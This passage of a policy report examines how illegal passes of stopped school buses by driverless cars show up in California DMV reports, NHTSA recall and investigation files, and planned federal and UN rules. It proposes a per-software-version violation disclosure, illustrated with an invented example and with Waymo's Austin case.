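California has gone further than the federal government. Rules it adopted in April 2026 require companies to send the DMV several new kinds of report. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers cars in commercial service, and a companion article covers testing. The last column of the table shows whether each report would include a driverless car that passed a loading school bus without crashing.

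| Report to the DMV | What it covers | Would it include the pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | The full federal crash report | No |
| Immobilisations, each quarter | A driverless car stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives it away | No |
| Miles, each quarter | Distance driven by each vehicle | No |
| Hard braking | Sharp braking by cars on a testing permit | Only if a test car also braked hard |
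| System failures | A malfunction that made a human take over | Probably not |
| Notice of noncompliance | A violation that a police officer observed | Yes, if an officer saw it |
| Answer to an information request | Whatever incidents the DMV asks about | Yes, if the DMV asked |

The mileage reports resolve the institute's complaint for one state, because they cover every company with a permit, not just the one that volunteers. According to the California State Assembly, the immobilisation reports include how many minutes the car was stopped, what the company tried before sending someone, and whether the car blocked an ambulance or stopped on a railway line. Until now the DMV had learned of such cases from social media and the news.

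If NHTSA cancels the Standing General Order, companies in California must keep reporting crashes under its June 2025 version. They must also give the state the full content of each report, which should include the parts that NHTSA withholds from the public. However, these sections of the regulation don't require the department to publish any of this data.

The new rules also abolished yearly disengagement reports, California's best-known safety statistic. In these reports, companies that tested cars in the state listed each time the automation switched off or a test driver took over for safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. The criticism is sound, since a company with nervous test drivers looked worse than one with complacent drivers,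 regardless of software quality.

But the replacement covers only a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car is about to pull away from a school bus with its stop arm out. The old rule counted that as a disengagement. Under the new one, the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned, because the sensors worked and the software ran as designed. Systematic violations usually happen this way, with the software breaking a rule while working as designed. California has removed a noisy signal of such faults, and the police officer's notice is the only replacement.

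According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV relies on the company to forward those notices. The regulation closes part of this gap by requiring an officer who issues a notice without stopping the car to send the DMV a copy within 72 hours. After a traffic stop, the DMV still depends on the company to forward the notice.

The DMV's strongest tool is its power to require a company, after a violation or a credible public report of an incident, to identify every incident of the same type. It can demand the date, coordinates, video and software version for each, and an account of the company's response. A company that fails to answer can lose its permit. The regulation doesn't mention encounters, but its list of what the DMV may request is open-ended, so the department could ask for those too.

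Companies must also certify that their software is designed to obey the state's traffic laws, except where breaking one makes people safer. That exception resembles the excused breaches discussed earlier, such as crossing the centre line to get round a stalled car. The certificate concerns what the engineers intended, so a company can sign it in good faith without having counted any violations.

### Recall filings and investigation files

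A violation enters the federal record most reliably when a company or NHTSA treats it as a safety defect. Companies must report safety defects even if no one has crashed, and NHTSA publishes those reports on its website. The filing for Waymo's school bus recall is the best public account of a systematic violation by a driverless car because it includes the software release, how the violation happened and the date of the repair.

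A recall filing still gives little information about how often cars misbehave. Waymo's lists the share of cars with the defect as 100%, which doesn't measure how often those cars passed a bus. A reader could easily mistake that figure for a rate of misbehaviour, or the 12 citations in the filing for a complete count.

The investigation files should contain the missing data, but the public versions omit both the number of encounters and the total number of incidents. NHTSA said that a majority of the incidents came after the fix, but that could mean six out of ten or 150 out of 200. Even with the number of encounters, nobody could calculate a rate from that statement.

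Some secrecy during an investigation is defensible, since a company may answer more fully if its rivals can't read the answers. The case for hiding a bare total is weaker, because a competitor can't learn how a company's software works from the number of times its cars illegally passed school buses.

### Federal and international rules in preparation

NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. NHTSA expects these to become one or more federal safety standards, which would be the first to govern how a driverless car drives. By law, each standard and its test must be practicable and objective.

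School buses would suit an objective test because their signals are standard and the correct response is simple. The test would need many trials, though, because a car that illegally passes one stopped bus in 100 has a 90% chance of getting through ten trials without a mistake. Each trial would also have to continue until the bus pulled in its stop arm. A federal standard could keep the worst software off the road, but someone would still have to count violations once the cars were in service.

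The agency's July summary doesn't mention AV STEP, a voluntary programme that NHTSA proposed in January 2025 to review driverless operations and collect more data from the companies that joined.

A United Nations regulation for driverless vehicles passed on 24 June 2026 with American, Chinese, Japanese and European votes. In January, NHTSA had asked for comments on a draft of the regulation. The draft would require a company to be able to monitor its cars in service and to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. NHTSA's outline of the draft doesn't list a duty to report traffic violations, and a company can monitor its cars without disclosing what it finds.

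The Alliance for Automotive Innovation cites an older UN regulation as a model. That regulation requires manufacturers to notify the authorities of any "safety-critical occurrence" while the system is on or within five seconds of being switched off. The Alliance favors the five-second window, which would replace NHTSA's 30-second one and reduce the number of reportable crashes. NHTSA prefers 30 seconds because a human who has just taken over may still be confused about who is driving. The difference hardly matters for a driverless car, since nobody is there to take over. The word "occurrence" might matter more, if regulators read it to include dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision.

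### A one-page disclosure for one violation class

A company could publish what an evaluator needs on a single page. The page would include a definition of the class of violation, the number of violations, how the company found them, and the number of encounters. It would also include the violation rate for each software version with its 95% range, the rate for human drivers in the same place, and the status of any repair.

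The split by version is the most useful for revealing systematic rule violations. In the invented example below, version B introduces a fault and version C fixes it.

| Software | Encounters | Violations | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2,000 | 4 | 0.20% | 0.05% to 0.51% |
| Version B | 2,000 | 16 | 0.80% | 0.46% to 1.3% |
| Version C | 6,000 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.004% to 0.12% |
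| All versions | 10,000 | 22 | 0.22% | 0.14% to 0.33% |

The rows above the bottom one show that the cars got four times worse and then much better, so the fix probably worked. The bottom row alone would suggest a steady rate of about one in 450. The company can publish all the rows without giving away a trade secret by calling its releases A, B and C.

The next table shows the form filled in for Waymo and Austin's school buses, using what is public as of early December 2026. The last column lists who could probably supply the missing information.

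| Field | Waymo's cars and the Austin school district's buses | Who could complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Passing a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm out | |
| Period | 19 August 2025 to 10 February 2026 | |
| Violations on bus cameras | About 25 (chance alone could give 16 to 37) | |
| Violations in the company's own records | Not public | Waymo, NHTSA |
| Encounters | Not public | Waymo |
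| Violation rate and range | Not public | Waymo |
| Violations by software version | Not public | Waymo, NHTSA |
| Violations after a remote agent's answer | One known, on 12 January 2026; total not public | Waymo |
| Human rate per encounter | Not measured; the same cameras recorded about 8,000 passes by all vehicles | The school district, from its video |
| State of the fix | Update complete on 17 November 2025; about six passes by 10 February and another on 25 March; recall query open | |

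Waymo could complete nearly all of it, since its engineers were already tracking some rate of illegal passes when they found the fault. If that rate was per mile, Waymo would have to search its recordings for stopped buses, which is more work but still feasible.

A company that chose which classes of encounter to report would be tempted to publish the ones in which its cars do well. A regulator should therefore choose the classes, perhaps starting with school buses, red lights, emergency scenes and closed lanes, and require the figures every quarter, even when they are unremarkable. Outsiders would also need a way to check the reported encounters, such as comparing a sample with a school district's bus-tracking records.

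California's DMV could try this without a new law. If it received a credible report of a driverless car passing a school bus in the state, it could ask the company for a list of every similar incident, the software version involved in each, and the number of times its cars encountered school buses. It could then publish whatever the law allows.
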